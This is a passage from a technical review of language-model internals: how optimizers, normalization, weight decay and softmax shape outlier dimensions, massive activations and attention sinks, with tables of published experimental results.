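$$n^2 d\,\kappa + \sum_{i\neq j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(XX^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2$$

The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. The left-hand side adds the kurtosis to a term for the correlations between different coordinates. If the vectors become nearly identical, as tends to happen in deep transformers, the total rises, so the kurtosis, the correlations, or both must rise. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the layers with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar vectors, and kurtosis and similarity peaked at about the same time in training.

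He et al. acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, because the correlations could account for the whole increase. This gap is where the axes matter, since rotating the stream leaves the right-hand side unchanged and only shifts the total between the two terms on the left. If all tokens had the same vector, for example, $\kappa$ would be about 3 for a vector in a random direction and $d$ for one along a single axis. The identity can explain why a network has a strong common direction, but not why Adam turns that direction toward an axis.

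They also split the change in kurtosis at each training step into a part proportional to the learning rate and parts proportional to its higher powers, and found that the higher-power parts drove the growth. This suggests that outliers come from large individual steps, which a theory based on infinitely small steps would miss. They also found that an architecture without the standard normalization layers had much smaller outliers even with AdamW, and they conclude that the extreme cases arise from combining those layers with a separate step size for each weight.

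The starting weights may also contribute. The essay *finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers* argues that initialization can create a preferred basis in the residual stream that persists through training. This might account for small effects that remain without Adam, such as the kurtosis of 5.0 that Kaul and colleagues measured for SGD with momentum. It cannot explain the much larger gap between Adam and SGD, unless Adam amplifies a preference that SGD leaves unchanged.

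## What makes outlier dimensions larger or smaller

Outlier dimensions first drew attention because removing them badly damages a model's performance. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and related language models, which learn by filling in masked words. Each layer of these models ends with a LayerNorm, which has a learned scale and bias for every coordinate. The researchers looked for coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this criterion. Setting the scale and bias of both to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 weights, but it raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random coordinates raised it to 2.31.

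When the researchers zeroed the 24 largest scales wherever they occurred in the model, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Size alone therefore did not explain the damage from zeroing the two outlier dimensions, which mattered more because they occupied the same positions in layer after layer.

Outliers also cause problems for quantization, which stores a model's numbers with only a few bits. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If the values lie between −1 and 1, the levels can be about 0.008 apart. A single value of 50 stretches the range to between −50 and 50, with levels about 0.4 apart, so most ordinary values round to one of five levels. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues kept the outliers in higher precision to avoid this. According to He and colleagues, Dettmers and colleagues also found that outliers had a stronger effect in larger models, and suspected a sharp threshold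 near 7 billion parameters. In 2023 Ahmadian and colleagues traced the outliers to training conditions rather than model size.

### Learning rate, epsilon, dropout and rotated optimizers

He and colleagues changed these conditions one after another in a 125-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. The Pre-LN model in the table is a standard transformer with a LayerNorm before each attention and MLP layer. The OP model is their own design without those LayerNorms. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row returns $\epsilon$ to its default. The table gives per-neuron kurtosis, where 1 means no outliers.

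| Training settings | Kurtosis, Pre-LN | Perplexity, Pre-LN | Kurtosis, OP | Perplexity, OP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (AdamW) | 25.6 | 16.00 | 3.6 | 15.64 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 7.1 | 15.15 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| $\epsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 6.0 | 14.89 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 14.80 | 1.2 | 14.71 |

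Perplexity improved with every change, while kurtosis rose twice and then fell twice, so the size of the outliers does not simply follow from how well the model predicts. The smaller differences in kurtosis may be due to random seeds, because kurtosis can vary considerably between seeds and the table doesn't include its spread. The drop to 5.1 with SOAP is so large that seed variation is unlikely to explain it.

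**Learning rate.** Lower learning rates also reduced outliers in separate experiments. In a 130-million-parameter model trained on computer code, lowering the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers without slowing training. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, a smaller cut, to 0.0006, had the same effect.

The algebra of a single step suggests why. Suppose an activation has the value $a$ and a training step changes it by $\delta$. Its fourth power, which enters the numerator of the kurtosis, becomes

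$$(a+\delta)^4 = a^4 + 4a^3\delta + 6a^2\delta^2 + 4a\delta^3 + \delta^4$$

The term in $\delta$ can be positive or negative, so it may cancel over many steps. The term in $\delta^2$ is never negative, and it is larger where $a$ is already large. Two steps of half the size move the activation as far as one full step, but their $\delta^2$ terms add up to only about half as much. The $\delta^2$ term accounted for most of the higher-power growth that He and colleagues measured in a Pre-LN model, and a lower learning rate, a larger $\epsilon$ and SOAP all reduced it. The researchers made these measurements without momentum. With momentum, successive steps mix and the term in $\delta$ dominates, so this explanation is less clear for ordinary training.

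Raising Adam's $\epsilon$ weakens its separate scaling of each weight. Suppose one weight has steady gradients of $10^{-3}$ and another has steady gradients of $10^{-6}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per step. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, it moves the first by $0.99\eta$ and the second by only $0.09\eta$. In the 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis fell steadily as $\epsilon$ rose from $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, and training did not slow noticeably below the top of that range.

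**Dropout.** Removing dropout increased kurtosis in both models in the table, and raised it from 4.5 to 28.8 in a third design with modified attention. He et al. do not explain this. One plausible reason is that dropout can delete a signal in one coordinate but only weakens a signal spread over many.

**Rotated optimizers.** SOAP, the rotated version of Adam, shrinks outlier dimensions. He et al. found that rotating AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, shrinks them too. Rotated AdaFactor behaves much like Shampoo. Both results held at several batch sizes.

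In these runs, the rotated optimizers seem to leave a strong direction that all tokens share, but it points between the axes instead of forming an outlier along one. By He and colleagues' identity, similarity between tokens' vectors must appear as kurtosis or as correlations between coordinates. The vectors were more similar with the rotated optimizers than with Adam or AdaFactor, but almost all of that similarity appeared as correlations. With Adam and AdaFactor, a noticeable part appeared as kurtosis.

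Kurtosis is only a rough guide to how much quantization hurts a model. With SOAP, storing the Pre-LN model's weights and activations in 8 bits raised its perplexity from 14.80 to 16.43, while every AdamW version ended at 59 or above. But the AdamW version with the larger $\epsilon$ had the highest perplexity, 216.2, even though two other versions had higher kurtosis.

### How normalization layers contribute

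Kovaleva and colleagues attributed the outliers in BERT to LayerNorm's learned scales and biases. But when He and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization under AdamW, the one with no learned parameters had the highest kurtosis.

The OP model also removes the normalization before each layer. To keep training stable, it multiplies each layer's output by a number below 1 before adding it to the residual stream, and it normalizes the queries and keys, the vectors used to calculate attention scores. He and colleagues tested combinations of these changes in 130-million-parameter models, all trained with AdamW and at similar speeds. The table gives the peak kurtosis at the input to the second layer block, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

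| Model | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Standard normalization before each layer | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| The same, with layer outputs scaled down | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| The same, with queries and keys also normalized | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| OP: outputs scaled down and queries and keys normalized, but no other normalization | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Scaling down the outputs and normalizing the queries and keys reduced kurtosis from 131.8 to 12.7 before the researchers removed any of the original normalization layers. This was most of the total reduction, so removing the layers does not account for the whole improvement.

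Normalization still seems to contribute, probably because a layer that normalizes its input receives a vector of the same size whether the residual stream is large or small. The layer can therefore add a large output to a small stream and swamp the differences between tokens. If attention also concentrates on one token, every position receives nearly the same vector. Both effects make the tokens' vectors more alike by strengthening a direction they share. Adam turns this direction toward an axis, so part of the similarity appears as kurtosis. This would explain why either removing the normalization or rotating the optimizer helps.

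An experiment with the final normalization layer supports this account. He et al. put a single LayerNorm back after the last layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter OP model. Kurtosis and similarity both rose in the few layers just before the LayerNorm but barely changed in earlier layers.

The researchers also trained models with 7 billion parameters, the size at which Dettmers and colleagues had suspected a threshold. With AdamW and standard normalization, average kurtosis across layers exceeded 600. The OP model reached the same loss with a peak below 10, so large size alone is not enough to produce extreme outliers. Raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ in the standard model also kept the peak below 10, but it slowed training significantly, which it had not done in the small models. These runs did not include SOAP and used only 6 billion tokens, far fewer than is normal for a model of this size. In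 a longer run with 1.2 billion parameters and 90 billion tokens, the OP model's kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than the standard model's.

The data also matter. In an image transformer with standard normalization and AdamW, average kurtosis peaked at about 20 and then fell sharply. Language models of similar size had much larger outliers, so architecture and optimizer alone do not determine outlier size.

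### Replacing Adam with Muon

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined three changes in a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-type model. They trained the hidden matrices with Muon, gave each normalization layer a single learned scale, and added a learned square matrix after the token embeddings and another before the output head. The added matrices can spread a large value in one embedding coordinate over many others. After training, they can be multiplied into the neighbouring weights, so the finished model needs no extra parts.

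The combination reduced excess kurtosis from 1818.56 to 0.04 (a normal distribution has 0). Intermediate versions, all trained on 100 billion tokens, show how much of this reduction came from Muon.

| Model | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, and embedding matrices | 703.23 | 12.3 |
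| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings, and single-scale normalization | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| All three changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Switching to Muon in its usual form reduced kurtosis by only 13%, so a model "trained with Muon" can have outliers nearly as large as one trained with Adam. One reason is that Adam still trained the embeddings. Training those with Muon too brought kurtosis down to 361. The remaining outliers probably come largely from the separate scale that ordinary normalization gives each coordinate, since replacing those scales with a single one made the largest difference of any change.

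The effect of each change depends on which others are present, so the optimizer does not account for a fixed 13% of the outliers. Park and colleagues did not test Adam with both of the other changes. Earlier evidence suggests that this combination would not have eliminated the outliers, because Elhage and colleagues found that they persisted under Adam with single-scale normalization. However, the model Elhage and colleagues used lacked the embedding matrices, so the missing test would still be useful.

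The learning rates also differed, at 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the optimizers take steps of different sizes at the same rate. But Adam's rate was high, and He and colleagues found that high rates enlarge outliers, so a lower rate might have given an Adam baseline below 1818.56.

Park and colleagues then trained the Adam model and the model with all three changes on 1 trillion tokens each. Kurtosis stayed low throughout training in the model with all three changes. At full precision, its average score on ten benchmarks was slightly lower than the Adam model's, 44.4 against 45.9. With weights and activations in 4 bits, it scored 35.7, while the Adam model fell to 26.5, close to chance on many of the tests.

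Changing the optimizer later may not undo outliers that are already there. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, fine-tuned an image encoder that AdamW had pre-trained, and large outliers remained whether they used AdamW or Muon. They proposed selective spectral decay, which shrinks only the largest singular values of a weight matrix. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same fraction. Their version adds the penalty

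$$\frac{\lambda}{n+1}\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,n+1}, \qquad n > 1,$$

so each singular value $\sigma_i$ shrinks by a fraction proportional to $\sigma_i^{\,n-1}$. With $n = 2$, a singular value of 10 loses ten times as large a fraction as a singular value of 1. The method reduced the outliers substantially and improved accuracy after 4-bit quantization by up to 7%.

In the most extensively trained encoder that Chavan and colleagues studied, the largest singular value alone accounted for about 90% of the largest activation in two of the three layers examined. But they measured outliers in the MLP layers, including in neurons, whose axes are already special. In the residual stream, singular values cannot explain why a strong direction lies along an axis, because rotating a matrix's output doesn't change its singular values.

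### Outliers that favour frequent tokens

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that outliers are more than a side effect of training in many existing models, even though a different recipe can remove them with little harm. They studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median activation was among the top 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions. They then set those coordinates to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

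| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions raised the scores of common tokens such as "the" and "in". Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted about 11,100 different tokens on the test texts instead of 7,500. With only those dimensions left, it predicted 195, most often "the".

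A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last-layer vector with that token's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products, so we can calculate how much any group of coordinates adds to the score. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as the other 5,084 coordinates together. They did so even where the model correctly predicted a rarer word such as "States", because there the other coordinates raised the score of "States" enough to outweigh the amount added to "the". The outlier dimensions therefore act as a nearly constant bias toward frequent tokens, which is useful because a few words make up much of any text.

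In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions to such scores roughly cancelled out, which fits the small effect of removing them. A third exception, Stable LM 12B, lost 19 percentage points of accuracy without its outlier dimensions, but those dimensions did not favour frequent tokens. Large, constant values can therefore have different functions in different models, or perhaps none. Older work on BERT also suggests this. Macocco and colleagues recount that when Puccetti and colleagues removed BERT's outlier dimensions, the model predicted frequent tokens more often, not less.

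These findings concern the last layer, where most of the outlier dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. He et al. found that their OP model and the standard model had similar kurtosis at the output end, even though the OP design greatly reduced it elsewhere. Last-layer outliers may therefore depend more on the prediction task and less on the architecture.

### Used by one model, unnecessary in another

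Two models can make identical predictions even though only one of them depends heavily on a single coordinate. If the first coordinate of a model's last-layer vector is always 50 and the matching output weight for "the" is 0.1, that coordinate adds 5 to the score of "the". A second model can use a rotation to spread both values over 1,000 coordinates, so that each coordinate holds about 1.58, each weight is about 0.0032, and the products still add up to 5. Deleting the first coordinate then removes all 5 points from the first model but only about 0.005 from the second.

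Deleting a coordinate therefore tests both whether a signal is useful and whether it sits in that coordinate. The experiments with Adam, SOAP and Muon mainly address where the signal sits. They do not show that a model without outliers lacks a bias toward frequent tokens. Pythia-12B predicted frequent words too often at training step 500, when it had only one outlier dimension. Its outlier dimensions began to promote frequent words at around steps 3,000 to 4,000.

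Kovaleva and colleagues also found that BERT could learn tasks almost as well without its two outlier dimensions. When they disabled both dimensions after fine-tuning the model on a sentence-similarity task, its score fell by 44.1 points. When they disabled them before fine-tuning, the score was only 1.6 points lower than normal, and the drop was at most 2.9 points on any task they tried.

In the fine-tuned BERT models, disabling dimension 308 lowered the sentence-similarity score by 23.4 points but the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical by only 2.2. Disabling dimension 381 lowered those scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points. Two published releases of the same BERT-base design have their outliers in different positions and with different signs, so calling 308 a similarity dimension and 381 a grammar dimension would apply at most to one set of weights.

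A claim about a direction and its effect is more likely to hold in other models than a claim about a numbered coordinate. One could test this for the bias toward frequent tokens, using the public model that Park and colleagues trained without outliers. Because the bias is nearly constant, it should appear in the average last-layer vector. If removing the direction of that vector made the model predict frequent tokens less often, the model would have the same mechanism despite its different training recipe and lack of outlier dimensions.

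## Massive activations and attention sinks under different training settings

Besides outlier dimensions, which are large at many tokens, many language models have far larger values at just one or a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these massive activations and defines them as activations whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. In Llama 2 7B, a middle layer produces about 40,000 activations for a short sentence, and at most four of them are massive. These are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

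Massive activations are not just the largest values in outlier dimensions. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, using Dettmers and colleagues' definition. None of these dimensions contained a massive activation.

An attention sink is a pattern in attention weights, not in the residual stream. For each token, an attention head compares the token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. It turns these scores into weights and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the weight goes to the first few tokens, whatever they are. On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest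 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur at the same tokens, but some training changes affect one and not the other.

### How a first token becomes a sink

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. It starts with causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same fixed matrix to it in every text. In the early layers, this matrix turns the token's vector toward a particular direction $s$. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so the token's identity makes little difference.

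A feed-forward block (the MLP part of a layer) then amplifies the vector. The block computes two projections of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two entry by entry. For these tokens the nonlinear function changes almost nothing, so each output coordinate is approximately a quadratic function of the input $h$. In the few coordinates that become massive, a single direction dominates:

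$$\text{output}_k \approx c_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

In Llama 2 7B, a normalized input has 4,096 coordinates and length 64, the square root of that number. Its squared projection onto $s$ is $57.6^2$, or about 3,318, if its cosine with $s$ is 0.9, but only about 10 if the cosine is 0.05. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions. The residual stream carries these values through the middle layers until a late block adds nearly opposite ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction.

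Normalization then turns the result into a nearly constant vector. Suppose the first token has values of 2,600 and −1,500 in two coordinates and about 0.2 everywhere else. Its length is about 3,000, so normalizing it to length 64 multiplies every coordinate by about 0.021. The two large values become 55 and −32, and the rest shrink to about 0.004. A token with values of 1,300 and −750 in those two coordinates ends up as almost the same vector. So once the massive activations dominate, making them larger barely changes the next layer's input.

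Each attention head computes the first token's key from this vector, so the key is nearly the same in every text. In some heads, the queries of other tokens point toward that key and give it a high score. Softmax then converts the scores $z_j$ into weights that add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the first token has an attention score of 7 and 100 other tokens score 0, softmax gives the first token 92% of the attention weight. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token therefore adds little to the residual stream, which makes that token a convenient place for attention the head does not need.

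### Changing the training settings of a 7B model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a Llama-type model with 7 billion parameters many times, changing one setting at a time. The standard run used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay of 0.1 and $\beta_2$ of 0.95. They say it used 100 billion tokens, but the step count and batch size they list amount to only 10 billion. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one early token receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

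| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| $\beta_2$ = 0.9 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
| $\beta_2$ = 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
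| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled while the sink ratio fell by about a quarter. Larger massive activations therefore do not necessarily produce more sinks. This is consistent with normalization removing most of the extra size.

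The three normalization variants nearly eliminated massive activations at equal or better perplexity, but sinks remained common. An extra normalization after each block limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so one huge value cannot shrink all the others. Models with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a sink. Standard models therefore form sinks through the chain from amplifier to sink, but a model can also form them without it.

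Massive activations and attention sinks also appeared when a single linear layer replaced each feed-forward block. The largest activation was still 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9%, but these values built up gradually over many layers instead of appearing in one.

The learning-rate and $\beta_2$ results are harder to interpret. The settings with the fewest sinks also had the worst perplexity, so the models may have had fewer sinks because they had learned less. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the sink ratio is a good indicator of how well optimization is going. But in one of their runs, keeping the learning rate high to the end raised the sink ratio to 56.8% and worsened perplexity to 10.7. Changing $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.9 is a cleaner comparison because perplexity stayed at 10.1. The largest activation fell by a quarter, and the sink ratio barely changed. However, the table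 gives only one value per setting, so it doesn't show how much the results vary across random seeds.

Gu and colleagues studied the learning rate in much smaller models, with about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run. Lower learning rates delayed and weakened them even when the researchers added training steps to compensate, so a shortage of steps does not fully explain the effect. The models themselves became worse at still lower rates, which makes those runs less informative.

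In the same study, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 15.2% to 18.2%, with almost no change in loss. At 0.5 the share was 41.1%, but the loss had risen from 3.72 to 3.80, and at 5.0 the model had learned little and had almost no sinks. Moderate weight decay thus seems to encourage sinks in both the 60-million and the 7-billion-parameter models, while it keeps massive activations smaller. Neither study explains why it encourages sinks.

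### Why massive activations grow and stop growing

If normalization removes most of an activation's size, it is puzzling that training makes the activation so large. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. If token $t$ gives the first token the attention weight $a_t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at that head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the first token's value vector is

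$$\sum_t a_t\, g_t$$

A token that receives half the attention of 1,000 later tokens also receives gradients from all of them. In the models that Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalization shrinks this gradient on its way back to the residual stream, roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the token's residual vector. A massive activation makes that vector much larger, which keeps a very large gradient from reaching earlier layers.

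This argument identifies a useful effect of massive activations, but training lowers the loss and does not directly minimize gradients. The experiments are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues changed the value vectors so that gradients through short ones, such as the sink's, became weaker. In one control run, they changed only the gradients and left the forward computation the same. The first token's activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained. Since the control model could compute the same functions as the standard one, the difference must come from how its weights were trained. The models had at most 1 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out that the optimizer also matters.

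The gradient argument gives a reason for an activation to be large but not for it to stop growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, attribute its peak to a balance between Adam's updates and weight decay. The weights that write to the massive coordinate grow as long as the updates push them outward more strongly than weight decay pulls them in. Suppose the activation's size $m$ is proportional to the size of these weights, and the outward push weakens as $c/m$. The pull of weight decay is proportional to $\lambda m$, where $\lambda$ is the weight-decay setting. The two balance when

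$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Quadrupling weight decay should therefore halve the peak. McClendon and colleagues trained a 51-million-parameter model with weight decay of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and found that the peak scaled approximately as $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Stronger decay also made the peak come earlier, and without decay there was no peak during the run. But they chose the form $c/m$ because it gives the measured exponent, so the match is not an independent test of the theory. The much larger activation in the 7B model without weight decay is at least in the direction the theory predicts.

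To test whether weight decay causes the later decline, McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay, using identical batches. Without weight decay, the median activation at the sink token kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also fell. This is good causal evidence that weight decay lowers the median, but not that it lowers the massive activation, which levelled off at a constant learning rate. In the ordinary run, the massive activation declined even though the weights that produce it kept growing, and the researchers could not identify why.

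Adam's scaling of each weight's gradient seems to help keep these coordinates large. In Pythia-410m, a public model with saved checkpoints, the unscaled gradients pushed outward at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the model's weight decay of 0.01. After Adam's scaling, the push was above 0.01 for the large coordinates and near zero for random ones. This suggests that the large coordinates would shrink under SGD with the same weight decay. But these gradients come from a model trained with Adam, and a model trained with SGD from the start might develop different ones.

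The random seed determines which coordinates become massive. McClendon and colleagues listed the three largest coordinates at the sink token for three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed:

| Version of Pythia-410m | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No coordinate appears twice. In the default version, these three coordinates were the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, so they partly substituted for each other.

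The 51-million-parameter runs used only about 2 billion tokens, and their largest activation was the top of a continuous range, with others close behind. In fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. The weight-decay continuations, and the experiments in which McClendon and colleagues shrank or enlarged a coordinate and resumed training, all used the small model, so their results may not hold for large models late in training.

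### What comes from softmax and what from the recipe

Attention weights under softmax must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant to a head. Xiao and colleagues proposed this as the reason for attention sinks. The first token is usually the sink because, under causal masking, every later token can attend to it. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the softmax denominator, so all the weights can be near zero. Kaul and colleagues combined it with OrthoAdam, their rotated version of Adam, in four GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and nearly equal perplexity. The table shows how often the first token received more attention than any other, and the size of the largest activations, averaged over layers.

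| Change from the standard model | First token most attended | Largest activation, first token | Largest activation, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 only | 2.4% | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam only | 42.4% | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 1.9% | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-1 almost eliminated the attention sink and greatly reduced the first token's activations, but barely changed the outlier dimensions at other tokens. OrthoAdam alone more than halved the activations at other tokens but left most of the sink in place. Sinks therefore depend mainly on softmax, outlier dimensions depend more on the optimizer, and the first token's massive activations depend on both.

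A model can pay little attention to the first token and still need it. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with softmax-1, and its perplexity rose to 29,214 when they dropped the first tokens from memory. When they kept one of those tokens, perplexity was 19.90. This may be because a few heads still relied on the first token, even if most no longer did.

Gu and colleagues tested the constraint on the sum more directly. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss was slightly lower. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, sinks appeared in 30.2% of heads. A 1-billion-parameter model with independent weights also had almost no sinks and no massive activations, although its loss was slightly higher than with softmax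 (3.10 against 3.07).

Sinks are also useful, because they let a head contribute nothing. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was always zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, and the massive activations disappeared. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already eliminated massive activations from a GPT-2 model, without hurting the model's performance, by giving each head a learned key and value.

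Existing models still depend on their massive activations. Setting the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero in a single layer made its perplexity too large to compute, while setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. They act as a constant that the trained model depends on, but a model that gets this constant from another source does not have to develop them.

A gate that can switch off an attention head removes much of the need for a sink. In the 7B model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a gate computed from the current token's representation reduced the sink ratio from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation to 186, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. A gate with the same setting for every input left the sink ratio at 41.3%. Sinks therefore probably allow a head to be switched off for some inputs and not others.

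Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suggest that sinks help heads focus on nearby words. Their evidence is that the sink ratio fell to 13.0% when they computed the training loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024. The largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470 in the same run. But they measured sinks in the first 64 positions, where this model had never been trained to predict anything, so the result is weaker evidence about how it handles long texts.

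Barbero and colleagues proposed a different benefit in 2025. According to McClendon and colleagues, Barbero's group argued that attending to the first token keeps a deep model from mixing its tokens' representations so much that they become alike, especially in long texts. This is compatible with the idea of switching a head off, since a head that adds almost nothing to the representations also does little mixing.

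Softmax and causal masking explain why sinks form and why they usually form at the first token. The training recipe affects how many heads have a sink and how large the massive activations become, and the seed determines which coordinates they appear in. A finding that some heads use the first token to do nothing is therefore likely to hold for other softmax models. Evidence across optimizers is limited because Kaul and colleagues used softmax-1 in all their SGD runs. Training a model with SGD and ordinary softmax to a similar loss would show whether sinks form without Adam's per-weight scaling.

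## Which features SGD, Adam and Muon favour

Besides changing the size of activations, optimizers influence how a network arranges its token embeddings (the vectors that stand for single tokens) and which properties of the input it relies on. Token embeddings are the easiest case, because a short calculation shows what Adam does to them.

### How Adam shifts the token embeddings

Let $h$ be a language model's last-layer vector and $e_i$ the output embedding of token $i$. Softmax turns the scores $e_i \cdot h$ into probabilities $p_i$, and the loss is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. The gradient for each embedding is

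$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h$$

where $\delta_{it}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. SGD steps against the gradient, so it moves the correct token's embedding along $h$ and every other embedding the opposite way. Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_i (p_i - \delta_{it})\,h = (1-1)\,h = 0$$

Plain SGD moves each embedding but leaves the average embedding where it started. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) showed that this also holds for SGD with momentum but not for Adam. Adam divides each embedding's step by $\sqrt{\hat v_i}$, and in their measurements $\hat v_i$ was roughly proportional to the token's frequency in the training data. Adam therefore enlarges the steps of rare tokens relative to those of common ones.

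Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, matching their frequencies in the text, and the third token is correct. The table gives each embedding's step as a multiple of $h$, leaving out the learning rate.

| Token | Frequency | SGD step | Step divided by √frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.55 |
| C (correct) | 0.1 | +0.9 | +2.85 |
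| Sum | | 0 | about 1.5 |

After the division, the average embedding moves along $h$. Later steps can undo this. If A comes next instead, the sum is about −0.35. The sums cancel over many examples with the same $h$ if the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies.

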